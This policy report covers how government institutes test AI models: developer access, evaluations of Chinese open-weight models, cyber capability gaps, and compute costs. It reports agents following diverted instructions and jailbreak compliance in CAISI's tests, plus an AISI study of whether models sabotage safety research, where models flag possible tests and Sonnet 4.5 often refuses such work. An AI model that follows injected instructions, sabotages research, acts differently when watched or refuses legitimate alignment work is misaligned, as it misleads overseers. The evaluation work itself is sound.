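Without a developer's help, a government can test open-weight models and closed models already on sale, but not unreleased ones. How much this limit matters depends on how far open models trail closed ones and how dependable developers' help is. Some evidence on both emerged in 2026.

### What stays under the developer's control

The table covers the four access arrangements, with an extra row for closed models that a cloud company hosts.

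| Arrangement | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights on the tester's machines | Nothing | Nothing in the tester's copy | The next model, or the weights for a time after launch |
| Closed model on sale, developer's servers | Every request and answer | The model, its safeguards and the limits on use | The account, and the model's written reasoning |
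| Closed model on sale, cloud company's servers | Whatever the contracts allow | The version on sale and its safeguards | The model, by ending its supply to the cloud company |
| Unreleased closed model, developer's servers | Every request and answer, and who is testing | The version, the safeguards and the timing | The model itself |
| Closed weights on the tester's machines | Nothing, unless its staff or software come too | Nothing in the tester's copy | Later versions, and advice on running the model well |

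Even with open weights, the developer chooses when testing can start. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, it said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls. A government that wanted to run GLM-5.3 on its own machines had to wait for the release or ask Z.ai for early access.

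When a government rents a closed model through a cloud company, that company receives the requests and runs the model under an agreement with the developer. The developer still decides which version is offered and which safeguards come with it. Whether the developer also sees the government's text depends on the contracts, so a government with secret test tasks would need to check those contracts and trust both companies to keep to them.

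The developer's own government can also take a model away from paying customers. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Anthropic revoked access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026 because of a directive from the US Commerce Department. Gold, in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, calls the directive an export control order. A tester with a paid account would have lost access too. CNBC's sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI now also need the US government's approval for their lists of early partners, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, although the White House calls the arrangement voluntary.

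### The American tests of Chinese open models

CAISSI has tested a series of Chinese open-weight models without asking their developers for anything. Most of its reports carry its earlier name, CAISI.

The first, in September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1). Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that the centre ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service. The centre compared the models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss (an open-weight model) and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyberattack tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than agents based on American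 frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. R1-0528 also answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the test of DeepSeek as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI "dominates". DeepSeek had no control over the test, but the tester was part of a government that strongly wanted American AI to win.

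In an evaluation published that December, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. It narrowly beat GPT-5 on one set of competition mathematics problems, by 93.1% to 91.8%.

The clearest dispute over method concerns DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the centre tested in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results showed the model performing on par with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it on par with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

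The centre reached its figure by borrowing a method from educational testing called item response theory. The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The centre estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the record of successes and failures. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it, and a 200-point increase in ability roughly triples the odds. The centre then looks for an earlier American model with about the same ability as the one being tested. V4 Pro scored 800, about 200 points below Opus 4.6 and 460 below GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison.

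This reduces everything a model can do to one number, so the lag in months depends heavily on which benchmarks it includes. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The gap was similar on a set of abstract puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps mostly secret, where V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%.

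The gap may exist because V4 Pro had seen the public questions, or similar ones, in training, or because DeepSeek reported the benchmarks on which its model did best. The second explanation probably accounts for at least part of the gap, because V4 Pro also did badly on the centre's capture-the-flag benchmark, which is public but which DeepSeek hadn't reported. That score, 32%, was partly an estimate that the centre worked out from a subset of the tasks.

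The centre says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, which is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking, though outsiders can't rerun PortBench to check the scores. The results also didn't all favour American companies. V4 Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model on price and performance, on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 the centre had found DeepSeek's models more expensive than a comparable American one.

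CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the centre runs such a test. The centre downloaded the weights of the Z.ai and DeepSeek models from Hugging Face and ran them on its "own cloud-based servers", using three types of Nvidia chip. The phrase suggests that the centre rented the hardware but controlled the software on it. If so, it did not need a government supercomputer to get most of the independence that open weights offer.

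The centre still relied on Z.ai's published advice. Z.ai recommended settings for the model and a prompt for mathematics questions, and the mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt. The centre also chose a compressed version of the weights, which stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers. To check for mistakes in its setup, the centre reproduced Z.ai's reported results on two benchmarks. A government that received the weights of a closed model would need similar advice and reported results to check its setup against, and the developer might not have published either.

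The centre judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at cyberattacks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had claimed that the model was between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8.

The comparison of safeguards is harder to interpret. The American models had all the protections the public gets, including any separate filters the developer runs around the model, while GLM-5.2 had only the safeguards Z.ai had trained into its weights. The comparison is fair for someone deciding whether to download GLM-5.2, because Z.ai's filters would not come with the file, but it is a poor way to judge whether Z.ai's online service is less safe than an American one. The centre warned that tests through the Chinese companies' APIs might give different results.

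One of the main advantages of open weights is that testers can remove a model's trained safeguards. The centre also did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with these removed, although it pointed out that anyone who runs the model can remove them. Its measurements of how easily people could misuse the model are therefore a lower bound.

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published the results on July 23, 2026, a week after its launch and four days before the weights were due. CAISI (2026) explained that they had run only some of their cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They had to estimate its overall cyber ability from a single 41-task benchmark, ExploitBench, with a wider margin of error than for the other models. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. K3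 scored 32% and never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. If the testers had waited a few more days, they might have been able to run the model however they wanted, but quick results were presumably more useful to people defending networks.

In June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, but the reports on Chinese models continued, so the restriction evidently did not cover them. NIST also lists an item on GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai released in August.

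Even these tests relied on American developers. To compare abilities fairly, the centre used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that had their outer safeguards disabled and aren't available to the public. It reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, presumably under special terms. Its agreements with both companies are "ongoing", according to a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Without these agreements, the centre could still measure what GLM-5.2 can do, but it could estimate less reliably how far it trails the frontier.

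### How far open models trail closed ones

A government can test open models without anyone's permission, and it could learn most of what it needs to know about AI abilities this way if the best open model were as good as the best closed one. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how far open models trail closed ones at cyberattacks. The open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

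AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks. A technically minded beginner could solve the easiest, while the eight hardest need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI used this set instead of its full set of 96 tasks so that it could include older models. When it repeated the comparison with the full set and 50 million tokens per task, each open model matched the same closed models as before.

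The second kind of test was a "cyber range", a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. In the range called The Last Ones, the attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model normally had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier for cyber tasks even when new. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few. It also can't always tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

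A model can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. By the American centre's measure of cyber ability, GLM-5.2 was also only four months behind, but Mythos Preview was released in those four months and scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench (57.2% against 21.4%). AISI says its result does not predict whether future open models will match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

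It also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from a test of cyber ability alone. An open model might be much further behind in biology or persuasion, for example, or hardly behind at all. AISI put V4 Pro about five months behind on short cyber tasks, while the American centre put it eight months behind across five fields. The two used different tasks and methods, so the difference doesn't establish that V4 Pro is relatively better at hacking.

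AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it made no special effort to get their best performance. It did not use the developers' servers, so DeepSeek and Z.ai had no control over the tests. Like the American testers, AISI could have fine-tuned the models but largely chose not to. Public testers who want to know what a determined attacker could do with a downloaded model could learn more from the models they already have before they need access to others.

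Open models are also a poor guide to how a particular closed model behaves. A test of GLM-5.2 may give a rough idea of what Opus 4.6 could do in a cyberattack, but it does not show whether Opus 4.6 would deceive its users or recognise that it was being tested, because those tendencies depend on how Anthropic trained it.

### A study of how closed models behave

AISI's own research on those tendencies shows how much it needs from developers. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research. The models acted as research assistants inside an AI company, and some tasks, such as helping to make a model care less about preserving itself, gave them a reason to do bad work on purpose. The researchers found no sabotage, though Sonnet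 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help.

All four models that Souly and colleagues tested are closed, as is the second copy of Sonnet 4.5 that they used to simulate the users and the computer system. The models must therefore have run wherever Anthropic and OpenAI allowed, almost certainly on those companies' servers or a cloud company's. AISI's own machines may have run the software around the models, but that needs far less computing power. Souly and colleagues don't name any hardware, so their work shouldn't be treated as an independent test on Isambard-AI, Britain's public AI supercomputer.

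Other details in the paper fit this reading. The team wanted its scenarios to look like real work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it intercepted the requests that Claude Code sent to Anthropic's API and copied their format. In one comparison, the team had to use the released version of Opus 4.5 instead of the early one because of "availability issues".

The companies also gave AISI different amounts of information. AISI could read the full written reasoning of the Anthropic models, but not that of GPT-5. This matters because a model may behave better if it identifies a situation as a possible test. When allowed to reason before answering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but Souly and colleagues caution that they could see much less of what GPT-5 was doing. It may have raised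 the possibility in reasoning that AISI couldn't read, and more computing power would not have helped AISI check.

The study was independent in other respects. AISI wrote the scenarios and improved an open-source testing tool until the models could barely tell its simulations of ordinary programming work from the real thing. When the automatic grader flagged possible sabotage, people at AISI read a sample of the flagged records and judged them all false alarms. AISI didn't need to own the computers to do this work, but it did need Anthropic to provide an unreleased model.

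### The interruption of British access in autumn 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, for approved partners only. AISI was not one of them, and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time it had missed out on testing an Anthropic model before release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a House of Commons committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access. He also said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The Greek news site Enikos reported that Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give more partners access, in the US and abroad, as soon as possible.

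On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior American official said that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

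It is less clear how far the companies complied. Mint says Anthropic appeared to have complied, but its evidence is the decision on Mythos 5.1, which came more than three weeks before the request became public. OpenAI declined to comment.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its ban. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the decision "a big win for the UK". Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI regained its access after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, and the actual interruption could have been longer or shorter. AISI had already been without Mythos 5.1 for several weeks.

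The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. The Indian Express notes that he did not list them all and that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. The one model he named, Gemini 4 Argon, belongs to Google, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan was confident that AISI would be able to test the new models, but said that a country reliant on "someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

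### What a larger British computer would have changed

A larger British computer would not have let AISI test Mythos 5.1, because the institute had neither the weights nor API access.

AISI could in principle have paid for access to models that went on general sale during those weeks, though its tests would have come too late to inform the release. This kind of testing needs a budget for API fees more than a supercomputer.

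With more chips, AISI could have spent the time on open models. It could have fine-tuned them for hacking, removed their safeguards and given them longer runs. Ministers would then have learned more about what criminals could do with a model that anyone can download. This work is valuable whether or not the White House cooperates. But on cyber tasks it would have shown roughly what closed models had been able to do several months earlier, and Britain had lost early access to the newest ones.

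A legal right of access, like the one in Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, would come closer to solving the problem. It might not have been enough, because an American company could not have complied with both a request from the American government to withhold a model and an order from the British government to provide it. The larger computer would become useful if a developer agreed to let AISI run closed weights in Britain, but after the export control order in June, the developer would probably need the American government's permission too.

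## How much computing power a serious test takes

A tester with access to a model still needs enough computing power to find out what the model can do. The amount depends mostly on how long the tester lets the model work on each task. A model with a small token budget may have to stop at its first dead end. With a larger budget, it can read the error messages, try a different attack, check its answer or start again.

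A test score is therefore one point on a curve that shows how success rises with the number of tokens used. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by AISI researchers, define the curve for N attempts as

S(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t).

Here sᵢ is the final score of attempt i (usually 1 for success and 0 for failure), and κᵢ is the number of tokens the model used before it first reached that score. The last term is 1 if κᵢ is at most t, and 0 otherwise. S(t) is the average score the model would have had if every attempt had stopped after t tokens. A tester can draw the whole curve from one set of long runs by noting when each success came. If the curve is still rising at the end, the final score is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

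### Larger budgets reveal more ability

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests of models on some of the institute's private hacking tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the limit doubled, so each further gain took more tokens. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens takes ten times as many extra tokens as going from 2.5 to 5 million, for about the same improvement.

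A follow-up in July, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, estimated how this affects the length of task that models can handle. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models on AISI's hacking tasks, the estimated horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that the horizon doubles every 40 to 50 days with 50 million tokens, and every 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million. A government that used a small token budget to save money would underestimate both how capable the models are and how fast they are improving.

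A small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. No model given fewer than 30 million tokens finished The Last Ones, the network attack that takes an expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on this exercise and on a shorter attack on an industrial control system, and found no levelling-off in performance between 10 and 100 million tokens.

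Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why costs are rising. Models are taking on longer tasks, and they are using more computing power relative to the cost of having a person do the same task. AISI's data suggest that the first reason matters a good deal, because even the successful runs that used the fewest tokens used more of them on longer tasks.

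### Where more tokens help less

McFadyen and colleagues tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Each model had ten attempts at each task and could submit several answers per attempt. In half the attempts, the model was told whether each answer was right, while in the other half it was told only that its answer had been saved. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget exceeded what published tests typically allow.

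| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
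| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems, and some models gained much more than others.

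HealthBench is the exception. All six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens, although the models could have used more than 600 times as many. AISI explains this by saying that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. A model that gives medical advice cannot check its answers in this way.

HealthBench scores rose when models could submit several answers and the researchers counted the best one. This scoring suits tests of hacking, because an attacker can see which attempt worked. It is less suitable for medical advice, because a patient may not know which answer to trust.

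A long run has also often gone wrong. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of 500 programming problems. The most expensive runs were no more accurate than those of intermediate cost, and in the expensive runs the agents kept reopening and editing the same files. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because stopping those runs earlier wouldn't have made them succeed.

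The budget can change which model looks best. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, GPT-5.5 completes about 14% of the tasks with only 37,000 output tokens per task, a budget at which the Claude models do poorly. If cost doesn't matter, Claude Opus completes the most. But AISI's comparison of open and closed models came out the same at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. A modest budget may be enough to rank models on some tests, even if it can't show the most they can do.

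Governments often can't correct for this when they read other people's results. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources, and 42 didn't give a token limit. Readers of those scores can't tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because it ran out of tokens.

### What one test costs through an API

Suppose a tester has 100 hacking tasks and gives one model 10 attempts at each, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The repeats are necessary because a model may solve a task once and fail it the next time. The most the test could use is

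100 × 10 × 50 million = 50 billion tokens.

In its March post, AISI reported that a run with this limit cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. The average is much lower because a run can end well before the limit. The 1,000 runs would cost about $10,000 at the average price, and less than $60,000 even if every run cost the maximum.

The blog post *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (2026) gives a similar figure. Citing AISI's paper on The Last Ones, it puts the cost of Opus 4.6's best 100-million-token run at about $80, or 80 cents per million tokens. At that rate, 50 billion tokens would cost $40,000. The post says Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token, so the same number of tokens would cost $200,000.

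These estimates cover one model, one set of tasks and one way of prompting. A full assessment would include other subjects, versions of the model with and without safeguards, and several rounds of elicitation. To give an idea of the scale, the main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues gave six models ten attempts at each of 398 tasks, a total of 23,880 runs. These would have used about 330 billion tokens if every run had reached its limit, but most stopped earlier.

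### The same test on the government's own machines

A tester that runs an open-weight model itself pays for machines instead of tokens. If one node (a server with eight AI chips) processes 5,000 tokens a second, counting everything the model reads and writes, then 50 billion tokens take 10 million seconds, or about 2,800 node-hours. With 100 nodes, the test takes about 28 hours if the machines are always busy and every attempt uses its full budget.

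The speed is the weakest assumption, so the table compares it with two published measurements, converted to eight chips.

| Tokens per second per node | Where the figure comes from | Node-hours | Time on 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro on H200 chips, four requests at a time | 7,700 | 77 hours |
| 5,000 | Assumption | 2,800 | 28 hours |
| 69,000 | DeepSeek-R1 on newer Blackwell Ultra chips, in a speed contest | 200 | 2 hours |

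The slowest figure comes from NVIDIA, which makes the chips. It is probably too low for a large test, because a server usually processes tokens faster when it handles many requests together. The fastest is based on a record that StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* reported, of about 2.5 million tokens a second on 288 chips. A public tester with an ordinary setup and a larger model is unlikely to come close to it.

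The computing power needed also depends on the type of token. At every step, an agent sends the whole conversation back to the model. If an agent takes 500 steps with an average history of 100,000 tokens, the model processes about 50 million tokens in total. If the model writes 1,000 tokens at each step and its tools return another 2,000, only 1.5 million of these are new. The rest are cached input, which is text the server has already processed and can reuse if it has kept the intermediate results in memory.

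On these assumptions, the 1,000 attempts would involve about 0.5 billion output tokens, 1 billion tokens of new input and 48.5 billion of cached input. Output is the slowest because the model generates it one token at a time. LMSYS's *SGLang and NVIDIA Accelerating SemiAnalysis InferenceMAX and GB200 Together* (2025) reports 26,000 input and 13,000 output tokens a second per chip for DeepSeek-R1 on fast hardware. Because most of the input is cached, a server that caches well could finish much sooner than its speed on fresh text suggests, but one that runs out of memory has to process the old conversations again.

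Caching also explains why API runs can be so cheap, since companies charge much less for cached input than for new input or output. Bai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used so much cached input that it still made up the largest part of the bill.

Owning the machines would not necessarily save money. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, 2,800 node-hours would cost about $67,000, slightly more than the highest API estimate based on AISI's March figures. A government that already has a suitable machine could avoid the rental bill, but the tests would take computing time away from other users.

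### Tasks that would take a person a week

Longer tasks change these sums considerably. AISI roughly estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. AISI also says that the relationship is a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. If that exponent describes how tokens grow with human time, a 40-hour task would need at most 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, rather than the thousand times implied by the rough estimates.

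The growth may be steeper than that. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of the longest tasks models can do without writing out their reasoning, found that tasks that take people ten times as long needed roughly 15 times as many reasoning tokens. Individual tasks can also fall far from the trend. Bai and colleagues found that about 7% of programming problems that experts expected to take less than 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem expected to take over an hour.

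One billion tokens per attempt is still a reasonable example, because a recent model used up to that many to rebuild a piece of software, a job that would have taken an engineer weeks. With 100 tasks and 10 attempts at each, the test would use up to a trillion tokens, 20 times as many as before. At 5,000 tokens a second per node, a trillion tokens would take about 56,000 node-hours, or 23 days on 100 nodes. Through an API, they would cost $800,000 at Opus 4.6's rate of 80 cents per million tokens, and $4 million at five times that rate. If each attempt needed 5 billion tokens, all these figures would be five times as high.

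More chips would let the tester run more attempts at once but wouldn't speed up a single attempt much, because each step depends on the one before. The 100-million-token run of Opus 4.6 took around 10 hours. At the same pace, a billion tokens would take more than four days. The developer gave AISI and Apollo less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a run that long would barely have fitted.

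A tester could use fewer tasks instead. Ten week-long tasks with three attempts each would need 30 billion tokens, less than the original hacking test, but the result would be much less certain. If the true success rate is 50% and the attempts are independent, 30 attempts give a standard error of about 9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for 1,000 attempts.

### How testers economise

One way to save tokens is to stop repeating a test once the answer is clear. In August 2026, AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduced optstop, a free tool that works with the institute's Inspect software. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, explains the method. As results come in, optstop estimates the model's success rate and a credible interval, the range that should contain the true rate with a chosen probability (97% by default). If the ends of the interval are θ_L and θ_U, testing stops when

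θ_U − θ_L < δ.

With δ set to 0.05, the estimate is precise to about 2.5 percentage points either way. The tool applies one such limit to repeats of a single task and another to a whole group of tasks. It can also stop when further results barely narrow the interval.

A tester who stops too early may miss a rare success. A model that can carry out a dangerous attack once in 100 tries will fail all its first ten attempts about 90% of the time. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so that testing continues longer.

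Pilditch tried the method in nine settings with about 2,000 trials each. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, and the scores changed by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. These were question-and-answer and writing tests, not long hacking tasks. Pass/fail tests saved less on average than tests with finer scores. The lowest saving for a pass/fail test, 59%, would reduce the example from 50 billion tokens to about 20 billion. But the example has only half as many trials, and Pilditch warns that smaller designs have less to save.

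A precise estimate can also be wrong. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true success rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. AISI suggests first running optstop on completed tests, then in a "shadow mode" that reports what it would have saved without stopping anything.

Other rules follow the same idea. AISI's *Early Stopping*, part of the Inspect documentation, describes skipping further repeats when a model keeps getting the same result, and concentrating on tasks near the limit of the model's ability. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, by Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, proposes sequential statistical tests for the same purpose.

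These methods reduce the number of attempts. Shortening each attempt is riskier because it misses late successes. Irregular, a company that worked with AISI on the March study, suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This usually falls as the token budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong failed runs. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible one for measuring what an attack would cost, but a well-funded attacker might be willing to spend more.

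AISI is also trying to forecast results at large token budgets from smaller runs. Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million. If each doubling brings the same gain, it should solve 46% with 100 million. The forecast will be wrong if the gains shrink or if the model suddenly starts solving a group of harder tasks. AISI still considers the reliability of these forecasts an open question.

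To decide when a budget is large enough, AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", found by checking whether a model has stopped solving harder tasks as its budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues use a simple measure of whether a curve is still rising at the largest budget tested:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

where y is the score in percentage points and cap is the largest budget. They call the remaining growth weak if g is below 1 point for each tenfold increase in tokens. In the example just given, g is about 10, so the tester should keep going. All ten models that AISI ran on its capture-the-flag tasks were still above the threshold at 50 million tokens. For HealthBench, by contrast, 16,000 tokens may be enough.

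### Whether money, hardware or access is the limit

Lack of money or hardware should not prevent a government from running short question-and-answer tests of models already on sale. A capture-the-flag test of such a model costs tens of thousands of dollars in tokens, or perhaps a few hundred thousand for the most expensive models. Getting access to a version without safeguards is a harder problem.

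Access is also the main limit on tests of unreleased models. A tester needs the developer's permission, enough days to finish long runs, and a high enough limit on simultaneous requests.

Hardware matters most for open-weight models. A government can rent it for a single test, so the limit is money. Owning a machine becomes more useful if the government wants to fine-tune many versions of a model, repeat the tests often or start at short notice. Staff time may still cost more than the computing. When AISI used AI models to look for security flaws in its own research platform, the whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens, but experienced engineers had to pick out the important findings.

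Week-long tasks could make money a serious limit on testing closed models, and hardware a serious limit on testing open ones. If a developer handed over closed weights for secret tests, the government would need secure machines that could run the model for weeks, and couldn't use an ordinary API account instead.

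## Which public computers exist and who may use them

Of the three governments, Britain's has made the clearest arrangements for its testers to use a public computer. AISI has guaranteed time on the state's AI supercomputers, the largest of which is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. The United States provides researchers with computing power through a national programme, and European countries share supercomputers, but neither arrangement clearly gives official testers a right to computing time.

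### Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI received £225 million of government money, according to TechFinitive's *How the Isambard-AI supercomputer is being used* (2025). A small first phase was open to pilot users from late 2024, and the full machine launched in July 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining a general-purpose processor with a GPU, the kind of processor that does most AI computation. The chips are arranged in 1,362 nodes of four, and the machine ranked 11th in the world in November 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*.

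It is the main part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which grew out of the Future of Compute Review. AIRR also includes two machines at Cambridge. Dawn has 1,024 Intel chips, and its upgrade, Zenith, is roughly six times as powerful, according to *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state's research funding body, jointly govern AIRR.

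Most users have to apply for time, which AIRR measures in GPU hours (one chip for one hour). First-time users can get up to 10,000 GPU hours and small companies up to 20,000, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Applicants with larger projects have to wait for a call for applications. One such call, UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, offers between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI and is open to public bodies as well as universities and companies. Running constantly, all of Isambard-AI would supply about 48 million GPU hours a year.

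AISI doesn't have to compete in these calls. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) turned the government's 2023 promise of priority into a dedicated track for AISI, which decides for itself how to use the time. The Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies, also has its own track. DSIT's guarantee gives no figure for AISI's share, although the government publishes some other allocations. For example, UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource* offers one group of research fellows up to 6 million GPU hours over three years, about 4% of Isambard-AI's capacity.

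Even one percent of Isambard-AI would be enough to run the 50-billion-token hacking test in the previous section about 21 times a year. Each test would take about 22,000 GPU hours, and one percent of the machine, about 54 chips, supplies 477,000 GPU hours a year. But if AISI could never use more than those 54 chips at once, each test would take 17 days, compared with about 16 hours on a quarter of the machine. For an urgent test, the right to use many chips at short notice therefore matters more than a large average share.

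The government has kept the power to provide this. UKRI tells the fellows that all use of AIRR is subject to the government's priorities and that they will get advance notice if these disrupt their work. DSIT also wants AIRR to respond quickly in a crisis, including a security crisis. Neither statement specifies how much notice other users would get or whether an urgent AISI test would count as a crisis.

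### What AISI has used it for

AISI has used Isambard-AI since the earliest pilots, according to an abstract by AISI's Jason Gwartz in the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard Summit 2026* (2026), a draft conference programme. He describes uses ranging from everyday interactive coding to large training and fine-tuning jobs.

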